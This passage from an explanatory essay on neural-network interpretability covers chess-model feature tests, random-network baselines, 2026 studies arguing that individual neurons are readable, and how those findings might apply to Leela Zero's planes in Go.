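Even a precise feature may not stand for a single fact. When one chess feature was active, a white knight was on f3 98% of the time. When the feature was above half of its maximum, a black bishop was also on g4 98% of the time. The feature may represent a familiar arrangement of pieces, though an observer looking for one piece per feature would call it a mixture.

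The researchers also had to leave unmoved pieces out of the test. Most pieces are still on their starting squares early in a game, so information about how far the game had progressed was enough to score well. An autoencoder on ChessGPT's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, reached an F1 score of 0.52 with unmoved pieces included and 0.01 without them.

A similar test for Leela Zero would need different properties. Some of its planes keep the stone positions throughout the network, so reconstructing the board would be easy. Liberties, eyes and final ownership would be more informative because the network has to compute them.

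As with linear probes, the comparison with random networks is essential. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for chance matches.

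If each of Leela Zero's 10,240 combinations of layer and plane had a 1% chance of matching a Go concept by luck on a few test boards, about 100 would match. A researcher who searched all of them for the best match should therefore test that match on new boards.

### The return to single neurons

Several studies in 2026 argue that researchers gave up on single neurons too early. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons in language models describe a computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, rejected superposition as the explanation for the puzzling neurons in InceptionV1. Cammarata had helped find the original evidence for superposition, a set of connections that appeared to spread a car feature into unrelated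 dog neurons, but now writes that no later neuron recovers the car feature from the combination of those neurons.

Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, and 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated ones.

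This is the most relevant of the 2026 results for Go, because InceptionV1 is convolutional and its neurons form planes. Leela Zero's residual blocks also help deep layers learn, so its planes may be more readable than those of the original InceptionV1. But a Go network may use concepts that no player has named, whereas people already have words for most of what an image network has to identify.

Cammarata also estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary checks and depend on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron detected "iy" early in training, then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These inputs can seem unrelated to someone who does not know how the neuron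 developed.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a language model's output, not just what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron makes the same contribution, "John", for two inputs with little in common, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper.

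In Go, a plane that is active in ko fights and near dying groups might do the same thing in both cases, such as raising the scores of urgent moves. But it could also signal a ko in one position and a dying group in another, and never both together. Finding that planes rarely signal two concepts in the same position would not rule this out.

A network can be hard to read even when its individual neurons are readable. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, removed the weakest 92.2% of activations from one group of neurons in a language model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They acknowledge that some neurons have several meanings. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest,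 but the number needed for each word or part of a word rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Du faced a similar difficulty with channel 118, because the 154 combinations of layer and plane behind it accounted for only part of its signal.

### Which planes correspond to these neurons?

The neurons in the language-model studies are temporary values inside a layer, computed just before the layer adds its result to the running total that passes through the network. Their closest counterpart in Leela Zero is the set of 256 planes between the two convolutions of each block. Channels 118 and 166 are not counterparts of these neurons because they belong to the stack, which corresponds to the running total.

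The difference matters because Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the running total but not in the neurons. One reason is that the running total needs much more compression. The same could be true of Leela Zero, where 40 blocks, each with 256 inner planes, write to a stack of only 256 planes. If every inner plane computed a different concept and the stack had to keep them all, each plane in the stack would have to hold 40 concepts on average. Less compression is needed if later blocks erase what they no longer use, as some do.

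But a transformer's running total normally has no ReLU like the one that ties information to particular planes in Leela Zero's stack, so we can't infer from the language-model results how many concepts share one of Leela Zero's planes.

Du's ladder boards would allow a direct comparison between channel 118 and a sparse autoencoder feature. A researcher could train the autoencoder on the stack after layer 4 and use half of the 50 pairs to find the feature that best indicates a breaker. The researcher could then patch the feature and channel 118 separately at that layer on the other half. If the feature lowered the probability of the ladder move as much as the channel did but disturbed the other moves' scores less, this would suggest that channel 118 also holds information unrelated to breakers. If the feature had a larger effect, part of the breaker signal would probably lie in other planes.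 If the two did equally well, the single plane would be the better unit, because reading it does not require training a second network.
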